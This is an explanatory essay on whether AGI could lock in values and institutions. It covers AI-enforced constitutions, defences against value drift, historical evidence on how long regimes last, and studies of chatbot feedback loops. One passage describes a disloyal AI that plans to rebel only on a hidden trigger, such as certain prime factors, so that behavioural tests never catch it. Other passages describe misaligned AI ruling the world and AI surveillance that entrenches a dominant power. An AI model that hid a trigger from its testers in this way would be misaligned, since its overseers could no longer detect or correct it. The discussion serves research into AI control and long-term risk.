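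The important requirement is that any failures are accidental. An official who makes honest mistakes is much less dangerous to a government than a capable one secretly planning a coup. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, the three researchers expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. So even if this step failed, human history would not carry on as before.

Keeping an AI's goals the same is a separate difficulty. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and arguments. Designers could leave out some of these causes, but an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. The same may be true of AGI, in which case learning could alter its values. If its goals were in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, protecting the file would be enough. The concepts used to express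 a goal might also shift. An AI told to protect "persons" might use the word differently after meeting new kinds of minds.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences designed to work even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. When a new or high-stakes question comes up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to change, and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Since the briefing might influence the answer, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate. This gets harder as the world changes, because a copy restored after a million years would need to learn a great deal before it could understand the question, and that learning could change its values.

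AI systems that do routine work could return to a tested state daily or hourly. They would lose whatever they had learned since the last reset, which matters little for guarding a building but a lot for scientific research. AI researchers could keep their memories if copies exposed to less new information supervised them and had to approve every new idea, though this would slow their work.

The institution could also put important decisions to a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. If five systems each have an independent 1% chance of having drifted, a majority will have drifted only about 0.001% of the time. Voting multiplies the computation needed for each decision, and it can't correct errors that most of the voters share.

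All these defences depend on telling a loyal system from a disloyal one. Testers would be as capable as the system, so they could put it through thousands of simulated crises that are hard to detect as simulations. They might also read its internal computations. However, testers cannot fake every situation. A disloyal AI could plan to rebel only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Behavioural tests would never reveal this plan, so the institution would have to supervise the system whenever something unprecedented appeared, or understand its internal workings well enough to find the plan there.

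The most drastic defence is to limit inquiry. An institution could forbid any reasoning that might lead to new values, which would halt philosophy. It could go further and stop technological and social change, so that its AI systems had little left to learn. If it did this too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Limits on inquiry also affect which values could last. Perhaps all institutions that thought hard enough about ethics would reach similar conclusions, wherever they started. If so, only those that refused to think about certain questions could keep very different values. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse.

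### Preventing disruption

The third claim is about a "dominant institution", one that no rival can challenge militarily or economically and that wants to stay in that position. Such an institution could spread copies of its software and essential supplies around the world, so only a global event could destroy it.

Natural catastrophes large enough to destroy a civilisation are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is about one in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. They would also be immune to disease. To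 last beyond the next billion years or two, they would have to settle other solar systems. Even if these settlements were too far apart to communicate, they could carry identical values and a fixed procedure for resolving any differences when they met.

Human opponents of such an institution would have little power over it. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and workers who can refuse to obey, but loyal AI systems could do all the essential work. People would have to actively harm the institution to bring it down, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it cost at most about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses. If the price fell sixfold per decade, the low end of the historical range they give, it would be about $2,400 a year after two decades.

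They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop others from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space that it did not control. It could still let people change its policies by voting. Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution, but on the models they cite, we would probably not see one for billions of years.

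The argument is weaker if no institution becomes dominant. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, its lead author agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. The powers might still set up a lasting compromise, or each might become stable within its own territory if defence were much easier than attack. *AGI and Lock-in* does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

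### Constitutions and treaties that AI enforces

In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes how one dominant power might apply these methods to a constitution. It would have to do four things:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to accept the AGI's ruling when its meaning is unclear.
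3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AI systems doing the enforcing have not drifted as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The people who wrote the text, or a system that thinks as they did, would settle disputes about laws passed centuries later. Judges today can reinterpret the text as attitudes change, but this method would prevent that.

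A single country could use AI to hold values and institutions fixed within its own borders without dominating the world. This arrangement might last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or could permanently keep a share of global power.

Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. They would also need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Verification would be harder between rivals than within one country, because each country would have to let the other inspect its most sensitive military systems.

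Such treaties could be attractive because many bargains fail when neither side can trust the other to keep its word. Suppose a rising power offers to respect a weaker neighbour's borders for ever in return for trade. Both would gain, but the neighbour knows that the rising power could break its promise once it is strong enough. If both first handed control of their armies to AI systems that enforced the deal, the promise would be credible. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same point. Being able to make credible promises gives even governments with no interest in the distant future a reason to build very durable institutions.

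### Long lives, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill adds three ways values could last without a constitution. One is very long life, since medicine might end ageing and digital minds would not age. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

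The example is weaker than it looks because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people's goals are partly about themselves. Copies of one person could therefore come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness. A government made up entirely of copies of Stalin might be very unstable, since each would want to be in charge.

Evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since Sandberg's finding is about how long rulers stay in power and Caplan's argument is about how far policy shifts when they are replaced. Sandberg's figure suggests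 that rulers who never aged would usually lose power for some other reason.

Groups can also change even if none of their members die. If a council of nine immortal people rules by majority and supports a policy by five votes to four, the policy is reversed when one of the five changes her mind or falls out with an ally. Rules can also pile up until an organisation works badly, and insiders can learn to exploit them. No government has ever had much central control over its society's culture. Long life removes one cause of change, but keeping a group the same would also require control over how its members influence one another. The resets and tests described above are meant to provide that control among AI systems. They would have to cover whole groups, because copies that work together could pick up habits that testers would miss by examining each one alone.

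Designing successors could also keep values fixed. Values have steadily changed in part because children do not simply inherit them from their parents. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and whoever makes them will be able to choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to do the same for their biological children. MacAskill argues that a dictatorship with citizens designed in this way would not need to frighten or spy on them, because they would sincerely support it.

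Values could become fixed even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances more because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them than because scientists change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, a society that gives its successors its current moral views might end that progress, even if everyone means well.

People might also choose to alter themselves. They can already change their beliefs and desires a little through friends, reading, meditation or drugs, but future technology might let them do it precisely. A believer could make their faith immune to any evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Some changes would last because the person would not want to undo them, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher combined with a desire to keep that desire. Social pressure could make such changes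 common among ordinary people too. MacAskill thinks this matters most if the people who alter themselves will also hold power for a very long time.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Each period of control gives the leaders the means to secure a longer one, so they would not need a method for lasting a million years at the outset.

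Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table shows three invented groups of regimes, all with a 10% risk in the first period.

| Risk of losing power | In power after 10 periods | In power after 17 periods | Never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| 10%, then half as much in each later period | 81% | 81% | 81% |

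If the risk halves each period, the chance of never falling is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If it stays at 10%, every regime eventually falls. A shrinking risk is not always enough to prevent this. In the middle row, the risk is 10% divided by the number of the period, so it keeps shrinking, but the risks still add up without limit. A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its future risks add up to a finite total, such as the 20% they reach when the risk halves each period.

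Lock-in could matter without lasting forever. If each period is twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, and the first lasts ten years, then ten periods last about 10,000 years and seventeen last about 1.3 million. Even if a regime had a constant 10% risk of ending in each period, one in six would survive for more than a million years. If every period lasted ten years, seventeen periods would last only 170 years.

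The arithmetic does not show that rulers could reduce their risk this quickly. They would have to gain security faster than new threats appeared, and an intelligence explosion would produce many new threats. *AGI and Lock-in* also argues that gradual lock-in would be easier than locking everything in at once. Leaders could spread the cost over time and improve the technology as they went. They could also put off deciding exactly what to preserve, and grow more certain of their values over hundreds of years. There might then be no single moment at which the values became permanent.

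Fast technological change might also push people to start making institutions more stable. AGI could think much faster than humans, so wars and shifts of power that once took centuries might happen within a few years. Hanson has written that a typical emulated mind might experience a thousand years in one ordinary year. Human leaders who only wanted to be safe until they died of old age might therefore need institutions far more stable than any today. Once they had set up the basic mechanisms, such as continuous vetting of important AI systems, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

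MacAskill thinks leaders may already be able to reach "escape velocity", meaning that their values or institutions last until the technology for permanent lock-in arrives. If he is right, the long-term outcome could be settled well before anyone has that technology. Even the US Founding Fathers might turn out to have reached escape velocity, if the United States develops superintelligence first and the new world order includes AI-enforced institutions based on their liberal ideas. That would require a good deal of luck, and the founders could not have planned it.

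### Confidence and objections

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would carry out the stored values faithfully. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology if necessary. They give at least a 20% probability that stability is feasible for trillions of years, and think it more likely than not if they set aside alien civilisations.

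These are not probabilities that lock-in will happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that trillion-year stability is feasible, a 30% chance that someone tries to achieve it if it is, and a 50% chance that they succeed if they try. The probability that it happens is then 3%.

A comment under *AGI and Lock-in* raised a strong objection to the defences against drift. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that rearranging matter in a new way would produce twice as much pleasure. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so a restored original would accept it, and so would a majority of any number of voters. The civilisation would then devote its resources to something its founders never wanted, even though every stored digit remained correct.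 As with other common errors, adding more copies or placing them farther apart would not help.

The reply was that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative", using most of its AI systems for narrow jobs and a few for engineering, and letting none do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. The reply described this as a bad idea. It might also fail, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. A participant in a forum debate about *The Control Problem* made a related criticism, that error-correcting codes do not carry over from one level of a system's operation to another. A code can confirm that a number in memory has not changed, but not that a plan based on that number still serves its original purpose.

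The same critic of *AGI and Lock-in* argued that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much value it would sacrifice. If the only workable method gave up 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would be more important to know about than the method's existence. Such a loss would give a thoughtful society good reason not to lock itself in, but it would be much less likely to deter a ruler who cares mainly about staying in power. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with AGI could be rich enough to pay for stability and still give everyone on Earth a very high standard of living.

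Karnofsky had made a shorter version of the case in the final section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), which considers communities of digital minds living in virtual environments. Whoever controlled the software could program the environment so that the person in charge never changed. If anyone was about to replace the leader, the environment could block the action or return everything to an earlier state. Someone outside could still attack the computer running the environment, but it might be light years away from any potential attacker.

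Karnofsky later named this as a weak point. He wrote that technology could remove some causes of change by ending ageing and the replacement of one generation by another, protecting societies from natural disasters, and helping governments monitor what goes on. Governments might also see less reason to change anything once there was little left to improve. But technology might not stop societies from attacking one another, a point Hanson had pressed in his criticism. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly asked whether natural selection would take over if several undying institutions with different values fought one another.

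Karnofsky thought military competition might end if one country gained a decisive lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend. If competition continued, the most ambitious and aggressive minds might fill the galaxy, which would also be a predictable outcome. A third possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it open. He argued that if this century decides which of the three happens, that alone would make it very important. He was far from confident in this reasoning, and he thought most of his case for the century's importance would survive without lock-in, because people alive now could still shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But if the effects of their choices later faded, those choices would not influence the very distant future.

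For technical support, Karnofsky relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, which he said argue that digital error correction could make a society extremely stable. According to its abstract, *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) assumes that stable AGI with definite goals exists and argues that such an AGI could fix its values permanently. This assumption leaves open the most uncertain step, whether anyone could build an AGI whose goals stay stable as it learns.

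Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill's account of AI-enforced institutions openly summarises that report, so the agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently. Formation Research agrees that digital systems could preserve values without error, but says nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction idea since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced it.

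## Historical evidence on how long values, laws and regimes last

All the direct evidence on how long laws and values last comes from societies run by humans, because nobody has yet built an institution run by AGI. Most national constitutions have ended within a generation, but some attitudes may have lasted for centuries without anyone planning it.

### The lifespan of constitutions

A written constitution is a deliberate attempt to bind later generations, and it has a clear start date and usually a clear end date, so researchers can measure how long the attempt worked. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every constitution adopted by an independent state between 1789 and 2006, leaving out only the United Kingdom. They counted 792, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that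 more than half of constitutions end before their twentieth year, and their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of nineteen years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that constitutions should expire after nineteen years, because he thought the dead should not rule the living. The average is shorter in some regions, at about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, according to the University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007).

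Elkins and his colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a head of government who wants more power than the text allows. Such a leader can obey the constitution, get it amended or reinterpreted, or discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he annulled it in 1937. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits but won amendments that lifted them, and their constitutions survived. Elkins and his colleagues also found that wars and other crises shorten a constitution's life. An easy amendment procedure and broad public involvement in adopting the text lengthen it, perhaps by decades.

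Norway's constitution of 1814 fits this pattern. Ginsburg and Melton credit its long life to how easily Norwegians can change it, according to the news site The Local. They also counted only 14 of about 900 national constitutions that had reached 100 years. That count makes survival look a little rarer than it is, because a constitution adopted in 1990 has not had time to reach 100. But if the constitutions that last longest are the ones people can easily change, a constitution's long life is poor evidence that anyone has managed to lock in its contents.

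A constitution's lifespan can understate or overstate how long a regime lasts. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian, and Colombia changed its type of regime several times under a single constitution. New constitutions also borrow heavily from the ones they replace. Across 92 features, the correlation between a constitution and its replacement is 0.53.

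Elkins and colleagues also found that the risk of replacement falls as a constitution ages. If the risk were constant and half of all constitutions ended within 19 years, about one in 38 would last a century and one in 2,700 would last 217 years, as the US Constitution had by 2006. A falling risk looks like MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of security helps leaders to obtain a longer one. However, the average risk can fall even if no constitution becomes safer. Suppose half of constitutions have a 10% risk of ending each year and the other half have a 1% risk, for an average of 5.5%. After twenty years, most of the higher-risk ones have ended, and the average among the survivors is 2.2%.

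### Attitudes that seem to have lasted for centuries

Economists have looked for less deliberate persistence by comparing places today with the same places long ago. In one of the best-known examples, *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied antisemitism in German towns. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, people in many towns accused their Jewish neighbours of poisoning the wells and murdered them, but people in other towns did not. Voigtländer and Voth identified 325 places with clear records of what happened then and a Jewish community again in the 1920s. In towns that had carried out pogroms during the plague, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as in the other towns, and the Nazi Party's vote share in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. Those towns also sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, deported a larger share of their Jewish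 residents and attacked more synagogues in 1938.

Most of these towns were small and few outsiders moved in, which may be how a local prejudice could last for 600 years, even through centuries when hardly any Jews lived nearby. Customs may also have helped, such as the Bavarian town of Deggendorf's yearly celebration, held until 1968, of a 1337 attack on its Jewish residents. The link between medieval and modern violence was weaker in cities that depended on long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750.

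Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for a similar legacy of the slave trade by combining surveys of individual Africans with records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. Members of the groups that lost the most people trust their relatives, neighbours and local councils less today. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that this mistrust began as a sensible response to danger. Early slavers relied on raids and wars, but as the trade grew, people also kidnapped or tricked their own friends and relatives and sold them.

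Mistrustful groups might have sold more slaves to begin with, so the association alone does not show which came first. The researchers therefore used the distance between each group's historical home and the coast, which affected how many people the slavers took. Once they accounted for how far from the coast people live now, this distance should not have affected trust in any other way. They also compared people who no longer live where their ancestors did, and concluded that most of the effect works through beliefs and norms that people carry with them. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen later re-examined the finding and reported that the effect varies in size between groups of people.

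Both findings concern differences between places or groups. A town could stay more antisemitic than its neighbours for 600 years while the general level of antisemitism rose and fell everywhere. The differences may also be fading too slowly to notice over a few centuries, but fast enough to become negligible over longer periods. If a difference kept 97% of its size in each 25-year generation, it would be about half its original size after 600 years and about five millionths of it after 10,000 years. Even if the effects are real, nobody in 1350 could have predicted them, and MacAskill's persistent path-dependence requires effects that someone can foresee.

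### Kelly's critique and the replies

In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many such findings may be statistical illusions. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, so two quantities that vary smoothly across a map, such as rainfall and church attendance, will often correlate by chance, and standard methods will show a strong relationship between them.

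Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, a fuller paper under the same title, demonstrate this with simulated data. They scatter 250 imaginary towns at random over a square map and give each town two numbers, one labelled historical and the other modern. Each number tends to be similar in nearby towns, but the two are unrelated. Researchers judge a relationship by its t statistic, which is the size of the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. By convention they take a t statistic above about 2 seriously, because chance alone should produce one only one time in twenty. In these simulations, the t statistic exceeded 2 in 38% of cases and 4 in 8%. Because nearby towns are similar, the 250 towns provide only about as much information about an average as twelve unrelated towns would.

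They then re-ran one main regression from each of 30 published persistence studies. Their method first removes broad geographical patterns, such as a steady change from north to south. It then divides the map into a few large regions, usually four, so that neighbouring towns no longer count as separate pieces of evidence. Only two of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5% level. For the German study, the probability of seeing a relationship this strong by chance rose from about 1% to 7%. For the study of the slave trade and trust, it rose from less than 0.1% to 58%.

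These results do not disprove the original claims, because with so few regions even a real effect has to be large and regular to pass the test. Conley and Kelly say of the legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

Defenders of the persistence studies answered that Kelly's 2019 version had tested many results in their weakest form. Kelly had used only the 1928 Nazi vote from the German study, although the other outcomes, such as attacks on synagogues, gave stronger results. Kelly had also used the first and simplest regression in each paper. They said most of the findings passed Kelly's own test in the regressions that account for region and location. The 2024 paper meets the second objection by using regressions with full sets of controls, but it still tests only one regression per study. The two sides have since moved closer on method. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026),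 in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, offer software for detecting and correcting spurious results of this kind.

After this dispute, the German finding looks stronger than the African one. It narrowly missed significance on a demanding test, and several measures of antisemitism give similar results, though they all come from the same map and so are not independent. Nunn and Wantchekon's comparison of people who have moved rules out many effects of where those people live now, but some other feature of the regions their ancestors came from could still explain the result. Neither side has answered what Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, in *Historical Persistence*, call the main open question in the field, which is under what conditions the effects of history persist or fade.

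### Whether the abolition of slavery was contingent

The present can be unusually influential only if its effects last and events could turn out differently. MacAskill's main historical example of events that could have turned out differently, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is the abolition of slavery. Most large societies had practiced slavery for thousands of years, but by 1900 most governments had banned it. MacAskill thinks abolition could easily not have happened, and that slavery might still have been legal in a world with our technology.

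He relies largely on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why a British movement against the slave trade appeared in the 1780s. Many people in Britain had long disliked slavery but done nothing about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this. Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and slavery became a test of which side deserved moral respect. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans, who had their own reasons to want a moral campaign, then organised one. If the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, that quarrel might never have started, and American slaveholders would have joined the sugar planters in lobbying London.

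The rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Later research has weakened the simple form of this argument. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) found that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Industry also does not make forced labour obsolete, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on an enormous scale.

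A better economic argument is that growth produced cities, newspapers and a literate middle class, which made mass campaigns of many kinds likely sooner or later. Several early steps against slavery did not depend on British campaigners. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in the revolution that began in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. But Napoleon reversed the French abolition in 1802. Many later abolitions are weak evidence of a general tendency toward abolition because Britain pushed for them with treaties and warships.

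The campaign against slavery changed the long run only if abolition itself was contingent, and not just its date. If slavery would have ended by 1950 whatever happened in the 1780s, the campaigners spared millions of people terrible suffering, but their effect on later centuries would fade. History has run only once, and the evidence that the date was contingent is much stronger than the evidence that the outcome was. Abolition also counts against expecting values to last, since one of the oldest and most widespread institutions in the world lost its legal standing almost everywhere within about two centuries.

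### Deliberate attempts to fix values

The medieval Church's campaign against Catharism was one of the more successful attempts to control what later generations would believe. The Cathars were Christians in southern France who rejected the authority of the Catholic Church and, on the usual account, believed that an evil power had made the material world. Crusaders fought them and their protectors from 1209 to 1229, and inquisitors pursued the remaining believers for most of the following century. The last known Cathar preacher in the region was burned at the stake in 1321. Some historians doubt that the Cathars ever had an organised church, which would mean that the Church had less to suppress.

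Whatever Catharism was, nobody revived it as a living tradition. But the Church did not permanently settle what people in southern France believed, and parts of the region became Protestant in the sixteenth century. The Church needed about a hundred years of violence to destroy one rival, and it would have had to destroy every later rival to keep everyone Catholic. It may therefore be much easier to permanently prevent one possible future than to determine which one happens.

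Hitler's regime had far more power over its subjects, but his "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. Foreign armies destroyed it, so its short life is weak evidence of how long it could have lasted in peace. But conquest was one of the regime's central aims, so its values helped bring about its defeat. Values that drive a government to attack stronger opponents are hard to preserve unless the government wins.

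The US Constitution has survived since 1789 partly because Americans have changed its content and meaning. Formal amendment is difficult, but judges have interpreted its vague passages to suit modern life. The framers tried to put three provisions beyond the reach of ordinary amendment. They protected a limit on direct taxes and a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves, but only until 1808. Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day of that year, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The third provision, which remains in force, guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up, so the states that benefit from the rule can veto its removal.

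### Four causes of past instability

*AGI and Lock-in* names four reasons why governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the list to show that past instability had causes that AI might remove, in the ways described in the previous section. They do not claim that the list is complete or that its items are separate.

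Foreign intervention is the easiest cause of change to document. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Of the 89 foreign occupations in Elkins and colleagues' data, 42 coincided with a new constitution. Outsiders can also destabilise a government without invading. According to Caplan, members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they saw that people in other countries were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

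New technology can change which values help a group succeed and how ideas spread. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from invasions, because other things changed at the same time. The German towns provide a small quantitative hint, as the medieval pattern of antisemitism was weakest where cities had grown quickly.

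In some successful rebellions, soldiers or police overthrow the government or stand aside while others do it. In the rest, rebels win even though the government's supporters stay loyal. AI that replaced soldiers and police would directly prevent only the first kind. Regime changes, whether or not they begin with a rebellion, often bring new laws. About half of all replacement constitutions took effect within three years of a large shift towards or away from democracy.

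The evidence is mixed on whether the ageing and death of leaders change a regime's policies. Caplan cites cases of communist succession in which policy changed soon after a leader died. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping's market reforms began two years after Mao's. The ruling party stayed in power in both countries. In North Korea, by contrast, the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without a comparable change in policy.

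Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, but he had not published his analysis when *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, so the figure deserves some caution. The gain could also vary widely between dictators. Suppose nine out of ten would gain nothing, because a coup or an uprising removes them first, while the tenth would rule for another 40 years. The average gain would then be four years. Stalin and Mao resemble the tenth dictator, since both died in office after decades in power. If most of the gain goes to rulers like them, ending ageing would greatly help the few dictators with a realistic chance of lock-in, even if it did little for most others.

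None of the four causes fully explains British abolition. No foreign power forced it on Parliament and no rebels took over the government, although a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 added to the pressure. The growth of newspapers helped, and older politicians died, but much of the change came from campaigners who persuaded people and built alliances. A government that had dealt with all four causes would still have to keep its own members from changing their minds.

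### Whether a record of change counts against lock-in

In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux and presumably will stay that way. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Past change does not imply future change if its causes are about to end, and he thinks several are. Societies have changed partly because rulers died, failed to control what their successors believed, and met threats they did not foresee. New technology has also caused upheavals, but these would end in a society that had invented everything there was to invent.

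The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this is likely for civilisation. We expect the ball to settle because we understand friction and have watched many wheels stop, but nobody has watched a civilisation settle.

The more that past change came from causes AI could remove, the less history counts against lock-in. If all of it did, we would expect the same history whether or not AI will make lock-in possible, so the record would not be evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1). If some of it came from causes that would remain, such as persuasion or shifting alliances among the powerful, the record is evidence against lock-in.

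If MacAskill is right about why institutions end, they should last longer where those causes are weaker. The constitutional data support this, since wars and crises shorten the lives of constitutions. Japan's history also supports it. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact, firmly controlled their rivals at home, and ruled from 1603 until 1868, falling 15 years after the American fleet arrived. But a single country proves little, and 265 years is a tiny fraction of the time that lock-in requires.

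For a regime to last millions of years, AI would have to remove nearly all the causes that end regimes. Half of all constitutions end within 19 years. Assuming a constant risk, the median lifespan would rise to about 190 years if AI removed 90% of that risk, and to about 1,900 if it removed 99%. A median of a million years would require removing about 99.998%. The step from centuries to millions of years therefore depends almost entirely on the engineering arguments. The claim that history is a poor guide answers an objection to those arguments but doesn't make them stronger. There may also be causes that nobody has noticed because they act too rarely. A threat that ended a regime once in 10,000 years would probably not appear in two centuries of constitutional data, but it would occur about a hundred times in a million years.

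## Studies of present AI systems and the values they carry

Hundreds of millions of people already use a handful of AI models for writing and advice. If AI is starting to fix values in place, people's opinions might be growing more alike, or the models' own values might be getting harder to change. Researchers have begun to look for both, mostly in studies lasting from a few minutes to a year.

### The lock-in hypothesis

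Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, proposed that chatbots and their users could lead each other into false beliefs. The large language models behind chatbots learn from what people write. People then adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers train the next models on what those people write. By lock-in, Qiu and colleagues mean that one belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, though not necessarily for millions of years.

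In one mathematical model, an AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person measures it with some error and hears the AI's estimate, which combines what everyone reported earlier. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate includes their reports. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and hear it back as part of its next estimate.

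The outcome depends on two weights. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as they give their own belief. The group settles on a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it travels from the AI to the people and back. If it is 1.1, an early observation has about 14,000 times its original weight after 100 trips, and new measurements can no longer correct it. If it is 0.9, the old evidence fades and the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

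Real groups may not cross that threshold so easily because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI simply averaged everyone's reports, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The theorem also does not quantify the error. The final answer is close to an average of early measurements, and that average could be very accurate if it included many people's measurements with independent errors.

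They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an expert who read all their opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their own opinions. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Copies of one model may also converge more readily than people do.

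Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the ideas in these conversations in a tree, with specific ideas as leaves and broad themes near the trunk. They picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score measures how large a branch is needed to contain two ideas picked at random. It is 1 if all the ideas are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

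If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. The evidence for the first prediction was mixed, since diversity among these value-laden ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence for the second was stronger. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with data, although other measures of diversity gave unclear results for one of them. In a further analysis that followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

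Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops happened. For example, a new version might be better at some tasks, which would change what people use it for. People could also raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot without their values becoming more alike.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

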